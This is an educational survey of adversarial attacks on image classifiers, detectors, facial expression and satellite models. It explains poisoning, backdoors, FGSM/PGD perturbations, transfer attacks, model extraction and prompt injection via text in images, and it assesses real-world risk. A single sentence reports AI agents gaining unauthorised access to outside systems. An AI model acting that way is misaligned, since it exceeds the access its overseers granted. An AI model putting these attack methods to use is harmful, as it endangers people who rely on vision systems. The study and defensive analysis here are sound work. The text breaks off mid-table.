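# Security risks of machine learning in facial expression recognition, object classification and satellite image analysis

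## What the three kinds of vision system do, and what counts as an attack

Machine learning models assign emotions to faces, name the objects in camera pictures, and find buildings and vehicles in satellite images. Developers show the model many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts it until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for what anger or a lorry looks like. Systems built this way have weaknesses that other software does not. An attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera, add bad examples to the training data, or query the finished model and work out private facts from its answers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

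### Classifiers and detectors

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue light. An image classifier takes in the grid and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. A classifier that reads road signs for a car might have only three labels: stop, 45 mph speed limit, and yield. The classifier is usually a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results on. Models have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of adjustable values, according to *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers (Lohn, 2020).

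The raw scores can be any numbers. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive shares that add up to one. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the raw score of label *k*, its share is

*p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

The classifier converts raw scores of 4 for stop, 2 for the speed limit and 1 for yield into shares of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the camera reports a stop sign. Engineers call the largest share the model's confidence, a slightly misleading name because it only measures how far one label outscored the others on the list. A classifier can only choose labels from its list. The recogniser that Lohn tried on a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall had no label for universities and labelled the image "castle".

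Training sets the weights, which start at arbitrary values. The procedure runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct label a small share. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that share. If the photograph above shows a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it shows a speed limit sign, the loss is −ln 0.114, or 2.17. The procedure then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. Developers often freeze the weights before the model goes into use, though some systems keep learning afterwards.

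This training procedure does not distinguish sensible patterns from accidental ones. If most of the stop signs in the collection stood under a blue sky, the model may learn to treat blue sky as evidence of a stop sign. Anyone who can choose or change the examples can therefore influence the weights. The calculus used to find how the loss responds to each weight can also be used to find how the loss responds to each pixel. This is the starting point for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters by calculation so that a model gives the wrong output.

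A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so it is little use for a street scene with two signs, a bus and a cyclist. An object detector returns a list of any length, including zero. Each entry usually consists of a box around an object, a label and a confidence score. Many detectors first propose far more boxes than there are objects, then drop those below a confidence threshold and discard near-duplicates that overlap. A car may use a detector to find a sign in the frame and a classifier to identify it from the cropped image.

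A classifier's errors are wrong labels, but a detector can also miss an object (a false negative), report one that is not there (a false positive) or draw the box in the wrong place. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, therefore lists separate measures for detectors, including the share of objects that disappear from the output. In the car, an attacker who makes the detector miss the stop sign does not need to fool the classifier that receives the detector's output.

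### The three tasks

Facial expression recognition (FER) assigns an emotion label to an image of a face. One use is driver monitoring, where a camera in the cabin is used to detect signs of stress. The usual labels come from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who proposed six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. FER2013, a standard dataset, contains 35,887 small greyscale face images, according to *Facial-R1* (2025), and adds "neutral" to these six labels. The larger AffectNet dataset adds both "neutral" and "contempt".

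Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish the expression a face displays from the state of the person behind it, and reserve the term FER for recognising the first. Even the displayed expression is a matter of judgement. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, give the example of a video clip that six annotators label neutral and four label sad. A benchmark that scores against the majority counts "sad" as an error, just as it would count "angry", which no annotator chose. Annotators' votes are often the only thing to check an FER model against, whereas the meaning of a road sign is a matter of fact. This makes it harder to establish that an attack on an FER model has produced a wrong answer and not merely a different one.

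FER is easy to confuse with face recognition, which identifies a person, typically by comparing a face with stored images of known people. An FER model's labels do not identify anyone. The same camera can feed both systems, but findings about one cannot be assumed to hold for the other without testing. In one well-known attack, printed eyeglass frames make a face recognition system mistake one person for another, but this does not establish whether any such frames could make an FER model label a frown as a smile.

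Object classification assigns one label to the object in an image, as the sign-reading camera does. Researchers often test methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats, ships and trucks. Because the pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, they take little computing power to process but are rather unlike the images from a camera on a moving car.

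In satellite image analysis, classifiers label patches of ground by their use, and detectors pick out single buildings, vehicles or ships. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) lists disaster management, urban planning and environmental monitoring among the ordinary applications. The standard dataset for classification is EuroSAT, which has 27,000 patches from the European Sentinel-2 satellites in ten classes, such as forest, river, residential area and annual crop. For detection, xView has about a million objects marked with boxes, in 60 classes, and its images are sharp enough to tell a small car from a bus. Analysts also compare images of the same place from two dates to find what has changed.

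Most of these images are optical. The sensor records sunlight reflected from the ground, often in infrared bands as well as visible colours, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes. As the satellite moves along its orbit, a computer combines the echoes from successive positions as if one very long antenna had received them, which produces a sharp image even at night or through cloud. Brightness in a SAR image depends on the shape, roughness and material of a surface. Calm water looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, while metal corners look bright. An attacker therefore has to treat the two sensors differently, because paint that changes a roof's appearance in an optical image may barely alter its radar echo, and a metal reflector that stands out on radar can be hard to notice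 in a photograph.

Until recently each task needed its own model. General vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, now do all three. In the usual design, described by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into the form a language model works with, and the language model writes the reply. Google's *Image understanding*, the developers' guide to its Gemini models, explains how to use them to classify images and detect objects. Pandey and colleagues tested the general models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on face videos without first training them for emotions, and *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) describes the same approach to EuroSAT satellite images with Gemini 2.5. The list of labels has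 in effect moved from the last layer of the network into the question. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026), for instance, the models are given AffectNet faces with a multiple-choice question about five emotions, and the options are shuffled so that a bias towards the first one isn't mistaken for recognition of the expression.

### What counts as an attack

An attack is a deliberate act meant to make a model err, fail or reveal information. Intent separates it from an ordinary error. A car's camera might read a stop sign as a speed limit because snow covers half the sign, which is an error, or because someone has stuck tape on it in a pattern designed to produce the same misreading, which is an attack. A single misread sign rarely shows whether anyone caused it deliberately. Mei and colleagues draw this line between natural noise, such as fog, rain and snow, and adversarial noise,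 which is made to mislead a model. The two need different tests. A camera's error rate on snowy signs is an average over the weather conditions that happen to occur, so it is a poor guide to how the camera would perform against someone who searches for the pattern it handles worst.

The usual reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leaves out inaccuracy and other design flaws, and it defines adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. This excludes pulling a stop sign out of the ground, which deceives human drivers just as well, and breaking into a car's computer to overwrite the camera's output, which is a conventional cyberattack. The categories can overlap,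 since a conventional break-in can also give an attacker access to the training data.

In misuse, the model works as its makers intended, but somebody uses its correct answers for a bad purpose. A haulage firm might keep the sign camera's log and use it to track where its drivers spend their breaks. An employer might have an FER model score how often shop staff smile. Both may do harm, but neither involves an attack on the model. However, the owners of general models often build in restrictions on use, and Vassilev and colleagues count deliberately circumventing these restrictions as an attack, which they call "misuse enablement".

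For classifiers and detectors, which NIST groups under "predictive AI", the taxonomy sorts attacks by what they damage:

- Integrity attacks aim at the correctness of the output. The stop sign that the camera reads as a speed limit belongs here.
- Availability attacks stop others from getting timely and reliable service. An attacker can corrupt the training data so thoroughly that the model becomes useless, or send it inputs that consume so much computing time and energy that the answer about the sign arrives too late.
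- Privacy attacks extract what the owner meant to keep secret. That can be the training data, for example whether a particular photograph was in the collection, or a reconstruction of what the private images looked like (model inversion). It can also be the model itself, which an attacker copies by recording enough of its answers.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by when they take place. During training, the attacker may control some of the examples, their labels, the weights or the program code, and these attacks are called poisoning. Once the model is in use, the attacker can change its inputs, which is called evasion, or query it for secrets. Attacks at either stage can cause the same failure. For example, a model may misread a stop sign because of tape on the sign or because of bad photographs put in the training data two years earlier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only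 when a chosen trigger is in the picture. It usually involves both stages, since the attacker plants it during training and later shows the trigger to the camera.

General vision-language models add another possible route of attack because they can read text in an image. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. In a street image, words on a poster could in principle work as an instruction. This attack would not work on a dedicated sign classifier, because it takes no instructions.

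### Threat models, white-box and black-box

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. Without one, a claim that a system "can be fooled" means very little. If the system reads road signs, a person with a roll of tape might be able to change only the surface of a stop sign. A contractor who labels photographs for the manufacturer could mark a few hundred stop signs as speed limits. Someone with access to the link between the camera and the computer could alter the pixels directly. Mei and colleagues call this last kind of attack digital because it changes the image after the camera has captured it. They call an attack physical if it changes the object or the imaging process beforehand. A digital attacker can adjust every pixel by an exact amount, while the person with the tape has to account for distance, glare and the angle of the approaching car.

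The threat model should also include the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, so "yield" counts as much as "45 mph". A targeted attack has to produce one particular answer, which is generally harder. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that give the attacker the output they wanted, so it measures different things in the two cases. A high rate for untargeted attacks does not show that anyone could make the car read a speed limit.

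Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure, its weights and, in NIST's definition, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can send the model inputs and see the labels or confidence scores it returns. Others have to prepare the attack on a substitute model of their own and hope it will also work on the target. Gray-box attacks fall between these extremes. For example, the attacker might know the type of network but not its weights.

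Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a model holds up against the strongest possible attacker, and a white-box success in a laboratory is weak evidence that a stranger at the roadside could repeat it. But a model may not stay secret. The buyer of a car can reverse-engineer its software, and Lohn points out that a copy extracted through queries makes the other attacks easier. If the manufacturer built its sign reader on a model whose weights anyone can download, the attacker may know most of the system before seeing the car.

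## When a fooled model causes harm

When an attack makes a car's camera read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the immediate result is a wrong label in a computer. Whether anyone suffers depends on the attacker's aims and on the rest of the car. The argument that a vulnerable model is a security risk has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Someone can make the model err.
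2. Someone with a motive can deliver the attack under field conditions.
3. Something acts on the error before another sensor or a person corrects it.
4. That action does harm.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that most academic papers on these attacks study a model on its own. Such experiments can support the first premise but provide little evidence about the other three.

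### Making the model err

There is plenty of laboratory evidence that models can be made to err. Lohn used openly published techniques to alter his photograph of Healy Hall, which an image recogniser had labelled a castle. The recogniser then labelled the altered version a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a human.

Outsiders usually know less about their target than Lohn did. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

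The drop can be steeper with commercial products. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used coloured light on printed photographs to attack the part of a face recognition system that rejects such prints when they are held up to the camera. In their best laboratory arrangement, 96% of the prints fooled a research model, but the rates on two commercial products were 10.6% and 3.2%. The researchers could not tune the colours to those products, which also rejected some pictures for other reasons, such as unusual lighting. Some of the successes may have been ordinary errors, since 7% of the prints fooled the research model without coloured light.

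However, a low success rate protects a system only if the attacker can't keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 48% chance of at least one success. A lockout after three failures would prevent this. Outsiders may also know more about a model than its owner assumes if it is built on a public one. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said they took models from third parties and trained them further.

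### Delivering the attack in the field

The main dispute is about whether attackers would bother with barely visible changes to an image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumption, that the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it only very slightly. They found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to be unnoticeable. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. An attacker could also put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

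In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the few they examined closely used decades-old tricks.

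This evidence is limited because a database of reported failures misses attacks that nobody recognised, and findings about phishing pages are a poor guide to attacks on road cameras. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Two reports for policymakers present the danger as much greater. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a hypothetical terrorist who paralyses a city's traffic by putting $1.50 worth of tape on its stop signs. It also stresses that programmers cannot patch the weakness like a bug, because it comes from how models learn. Lohn, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the vulnerabilities "pervasive and inexpensive to exploit", because tools for attacking models already circulate widely.

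The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that changes must be invisible, and tape on a sign is visible. But the Belfer Center's scenario depends on two disputed assumptions, that the tape works on real cars and that a misread sign leads to a crash. Knocking a sign down is not always a good substitute for tape, because human drivers notice a missing sign, whereas a taped sign that they can still read may stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny.

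The attacker's resources matter too. Raff and colleagues consider attacks that need full knowledge of the model impractical against most companies, because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do damage. They except governments, whose opponents include other states, and banks. They also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on the models will eventually become the easiest route. Attacks may also be getting easier to carry out, as one expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, sees AI tools lowering the barriers for cybercriminals and fraudsters.

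One of the real cases that Raff and colleagues examined partly supports both sides. Fraudsters in China stole photographs of people's faces, animated them as deepfakes and used them to pass the face recognition check of a government tax system. They then issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. As the sceptics would predict, the fraudsters imitated real faces instead of calculating adversarial examples, but they did deliberately fool a vision system, at great cost to its owner.

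### What practitioners report

People who build and protect machine learning systems mostly agree with the sceptics, though few of those surveyed work with cameras. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world. The researchers suggest this may be because the organisations had no products such as cars or drones, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to carmakers.

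Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 17.3% had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Two of the five reported image recognition errors that led self-driving vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third described data labellers who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This case challenges Raff and colleagues' view that poisoning is unrealistic for a typical company, because the labellers already had access to the data through their job.

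The most common reason the practitioners gave for dismissing evasion attacks was that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs. The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in only 4.1% of cases, but had enough access for evasion without seeing the model in 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". A camera on a public street is an exception, since anyone can put something in front of it.

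Of the 40 industry workers whom Cao and colleagues surveyed, 78% thought attacks with no limit on visible changes were more harmful than barely perceptible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The respondents had just seen examples and success rates that included the researchers' own coloured-light attack, which may have influenced their answers.

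A lack of concern may also reflect people's training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a cybersecurity background worried more about these attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The study surveyed only 12 people, so this is weak evidence at best.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that relatively few incidents have been documented and that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers. It nonetheless advises preparing for attacks optimised against a particular model, because they could do great damage. Its account of attackers' habits relies on Apruzzese and colleagues and on earlier survey work by Grosse and colleagues rather than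 on a new count.

The security flaws from 2025 and 2026 that Pustozerova and colleagues list, such as EchoLeak and Reprompt, affect AI agents built on language models. The researchers also mention recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Because the agents themselves broke in, these cases are not attacks on a model, and they don't show how often anyone attacks cameras.

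### Acting on the error

A model is usually one of several components, and the others may catch its mistakes. Lohn gives the example of a car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The car might still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, or because its makers programmed it never to cross a blind junction at speed. Gilmer and colleagues add that carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow over and recognisers sometimes miss them.

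These safeguards help only if they can detect the error in time. Radar can't catch a misread speed limit sign. An FER model may have no second instrument to check its output, because no sensor measures sadness directly. An analyst of satellite images often has hours to compare a suspicious detection with an earlier picture, but if the model misses a vehicle, nothing prompts the analyst to look.

A model's errors can also affect how a vehicle moves. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent published a video in which a small sticker on the road makes a Tesla veer to the left. The video shows that a car can act on such an error, but because the company staged the demonstration, it is not evidence that a criminal would try to cause one.

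The Belfer Center describes attacks meant to destroy an operator's trust in a system. If a security camera reports every passing cat as an intruder, the staff may switch it off, and a real intruder can then walk past undetected.

### Three kinds of harm

The last premise can fail even when the others hold, because an attacker may get the wrong label they wanted and still not achieve their aim. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern on a hat that stops a system from recognising the wearer's face. Any guard who sees a conspicuous sticker on the forehead can also tell that the wearer is hiding something. The same error can be trivial in one system and serious in another, so it helps to separate harms by who or what suffers.

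- Harm to user experience leaves the people who use a system, or whom it assesses, worse served. Examples are a wrong response, an unfair refusal, lost money or a leaked photograph.
- Harm to safety is injury, death or physical damage.
- Harm to national security weakens a state's ability to defend itself, to find out what other states are doing or to keep essential services running.

Engineers also use "safety" in a broader sense. Pustozerova and colleagues use it to mean protecting outsiders from an AI system, and "security" to mean protecting the system from malicious outsiders. An attack on a car's camera can be a failure of both safety and security.

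The kind of harm a fooled model causes depends on the consequences of the error, not on the type of sensor. Suppose someone tampers with a car's cabin camera so that the system classifies a distressed driver as calm. If the car uses this result only to choose music, the driver gets the wrong playlist, which affects only the user experience. If the car uses it to decide whether to suggest a break, the same error could contribute to a crash.

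The location of an incident can also mislead people about the type of harm. If an attack on a consumer drone's camera sends the drone over an airbase fence and into a parked car, this is a safety problem. It becomes a national security problem if the drone stops military aircraft from taking off, or if someone steers it there to photograph the aircraft.

Manipulating satellite image analysis can harm individuals as well as national security. If a false analysis ruins a farmer's crop insurance claim, the farmer loses money. This counts as harm to user experience because the farmer is a person the system assessed. If the same manipulation distorted a government's estimate of the whole harvest, and the government then failed to build up food reserves, the harm would be national.

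### Expected loss

The four premises can be combined into a rough estimate of risk:

expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance it works × chance it is not corrected × size of the harm

An attack's success rate alone is a poor guide to whether it will cause harm. Suppose a printed pattern hides a person from a security camera's object detector 95% of the time, and two businesses use the same camera. All the figures in the table are made up, and each chance applies only if the step before it has happened.

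| | Garden centre with a guard | Unstaffed electronics warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 1% | 20% |
| Chance it works | 95% | 95% |
| Chance it is not corrected | 10% | 80% |
| Size of the harm | £5,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £4.75 | £76,000 |

The warehouse's expected loss is 16,000 times as large, although the attack works equally well at both sites. If the pattern worked only 10% of the time outside the laboratory, the warehouse's expected loss would fall to £8,000. If instead a guard reduced the chance of an uncorrected error from 80% to 8%, it would fall to £7,600 without any change to the model.

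Raff and colleagues use similar reasoning to ask when it is worth hardening the model itself against attacks, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that none fools the hardened one and that all errors are equally harmful. The ordinary model then errs on (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* of its inputs and the hardened one on 1 − *A* + *z*, so hardening reduces errors only when *z* is less than *pA*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, it must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points to be worthwhile, even before counting the extra cost of training. A larger loss of accuracy is acceptable if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it would at the warehouse.

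The formula has limits. The chances are not fixed, because attackers choose their targets and try more often to attack valuable ones. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £76 billion has the same expected loss as the warehouse, yet no government would treat the two alike. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects frequent, substantial security incidents and considers a catastrophe unlikely but plausible, for instance through an attack on critical services.

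The chance of an attempt is the hardest figure to estimate. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.2% of practitioners rated the likelihood of an attack on their systems in the next year as high or very high, and 49.6% rated it as low or very low, but these are opinions rather than measured rates. The warehouse's owner can instead work out the minimum chance of an attempt that would justify a safeguard. With the same invented figures, a guard saves an average of £342,000 per attempt and costs £30,000 a year, so hiring one is worthwhile if the chance of an attempt is above about 9% a year.

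## Changing the input: adversarial examples and patches

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to a picture of a stop sign will make the model misread it, whereas most random changes have no effect. The attacker does this by reversing the training process, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to raise the loss.

### From a gradient to an attack

In the earlier example, the sign reader gave a photograph raw scores of 4 for stop, 2 for the speed limit and 1 for yield. The share for stop was 84.4% and the loss was 0.17. The attacker needs to know how the loss would change if one pixel were slightly brighter, and calculates this by working backwards from the loss to the pixel.

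The first step is to find how fast the loss changes with each raw score. With the softmax function and a logarithmic loss, this rate is the label's share minus one for the correct label and the share itself for every other label. The rates are −0.156 for stop, 0.114 for the speed limit and 0.042 for yield, so the loss rises if the stop score falls or either of the other scores rises.

The second step is to find how each raw score responds to the pixel. The computer works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights. Suppose that brightening the pixel value by one unit would lower the stop score by 0.02, raise the speed limit score by 0.01 and not change the yield score. The loss then changes by (−0.156 × −0.02) + (0.114 × 0.01), or about 0.0043 per unit. This is positive, so brightening the pixel increases the loss. If it were negative, the attacker would darken the pixel instead.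 One backward pass computes this figure for every pixel value, and the full list is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and *x*′ is the altered one.
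- *y* is the correct label and *θ* stands for all the model's weights.
- *L* is the loss, and ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L* is its gradient with respect to the picture.
- sign replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient value, so a pixel with a strong influence on the loss moves no further than one with a weak influence. Because the limit applies to each value separately, changing one pixel a lot doesn't reduce how much another can change. If the loss were linear in the input, moving every value by the full *ε* in the direction of its sign would increase the loss as much as the limit allows.

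In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. According to Chen's lecture slides, *Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, the classifier labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3%. With a larger change, the method made another network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A system whose only defence was to reject low-confidence answers would therefore have let most of these errors through.

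In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want, such as the speed limit, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that this loss falls.

### Repeating the step

The gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, and it changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's resistance:

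*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Π(*x<sub>t</sub>* + *α* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x<sub>t</sub>*, *y*)))

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the picture after *t* steps and *α* (alpha) is the size of one step. Π is projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest value inside it. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with *ε* set to 8 and *α* to 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient for that pixel later turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106.

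Mądry and colleagues measured how much repeated steps strengthen an attack, using a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, one step reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing a model only with a one-step attack may therefore overstate its robustness.

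They also tested whether the attack's success depends on where it starts. For each of several pictures, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points within the allowed range. The attacks ended at very different altered pictures, but the losses were almost the same. They conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will do much better. They have tested this only on particular networks and have not proved it, and they accept that rare, far more damaging pictures could exist.

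A success rate also means little unless *ε* is reported with it. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which a human could not classify either.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, is simple enough to show why faint changes can matter. In this example, the total is the score for "stop" minus the score for "speed limit", so the model outputs "stop" whenever the total is above zero. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. These values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are assumed to have an average absolute size of 0.01.

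The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, or about 3% of the scale, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. A single change shifts the lead by only about 0.0003. But all the shifts point the same way, so the total is the size of each change times the average weight times the number of values:

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A lead of 0.5 falls to −0.46, and the model labels the picture "speed limit". A lead of 2 falls to 1.04, so the label does not change. The attack succeeds on pictures where the model's original lead was smaller than this drop.

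Random noise of the same strength does far less because most of its effects cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values, which gives 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The calculated change produces a shift about 55 times as large, although the two can look equally faint. A camera can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail against an attack. A sharper camera does not remove the problem, since more pixels give the attacker more values to change.

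Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. For a linear classifier, the one-step attack produces the worst possible change within the limit.

How noticeable the change is depends on *ε*. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, asked people to sort 50 pictures, half of them altered. Participants identified 27.4% of the altered pictures with *ε* set to 8/255, and 42% with it set to 16/255. They were looking for alterations, which a busy moderator or driver would not be.

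Neural networks are not linear, so the linear account is only an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the approximation is good because designers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If networks were exactly linear, repeating the step would gain nothing. Mądry and colleagues found that one step works nearly as well as many only when *ε* is small. They also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient, and larger changes followed the gradient's direction less closely.

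A large number of pixels does not make every model vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot resist adversarial changes to its input, whereas a network with at least one hidden layer can in principle represent a function that does. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

### Attacking without access

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, but the maker of a car or a satellite service normally keeps them secret. One way round this is transfer, in which a picture made to fool a substitute model also fools the target.

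The linear example shows why this can work. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for three quarters of the pixel values. Changes to those values lower the target's lead, and changes to the remaining quarter raise it. If large and small weights are evenly spread between the two groups, the net shift is half of 0.96, or 0.48. The attack no longer lowers the lead if the signs match for half of the values or fewer.

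Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. They tested this by taking images made to fool one network and giving them to two other models. When a linear classifier and the original network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3%. They conclude that linear behaviour explains a significant part, but not all, of why adversarial examples transfer between models.

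In early experiments, attackers found it much easier to make an altered image fool a second model than to make that model give a label they had chosen. Chen reports tests from 2017 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More than 60% of the untargeted examples, which were meant to cause any error, also fooled other models. Fewer than 5% of the targeted examples, which were meant to produce a chosen label, received the same label from two models. The researchers then altered each picture to fool several models at once, reasoning that such a change probably exploits something those models share with the target. This raised the targeted success rate significantly.

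An attacker can get a closer substitute through model extraction, which means training a copy on the target's recorded answers. The linear model again shows how answers can reveal weights. It has 3,072 weights and perhaps one constant, and each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 3,073 suitably chosen pictures are enough to solve for the whole model. A deep network can't be solved this easily, and the copy is usually an approximation. A service that returns only a label also reveals less per query than one that returns every share. Like any substitute, though, an imperfect copy is useful if its gradients point in roughly the right direction.

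An attacker can also use queries without building a copy of the target model. Guo and colleagues list methods that estimate the gradient from the target model's outputs. In the simplest, the attacker changes one pixel value at a time and sees how the scores change. A single estimate for a 3,072-value picture would take more than 3,000 queries, which an online service might detect or charge for. The method also needs scores, which a camera in someone else's car may not return.

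### How much secrecy helps

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack becomes with each piece of information the attacker lacks. They used the fast gradient sign method to attack a small network that classified 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute network, and one without the training data had to assemble a collection of pictures first.

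| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
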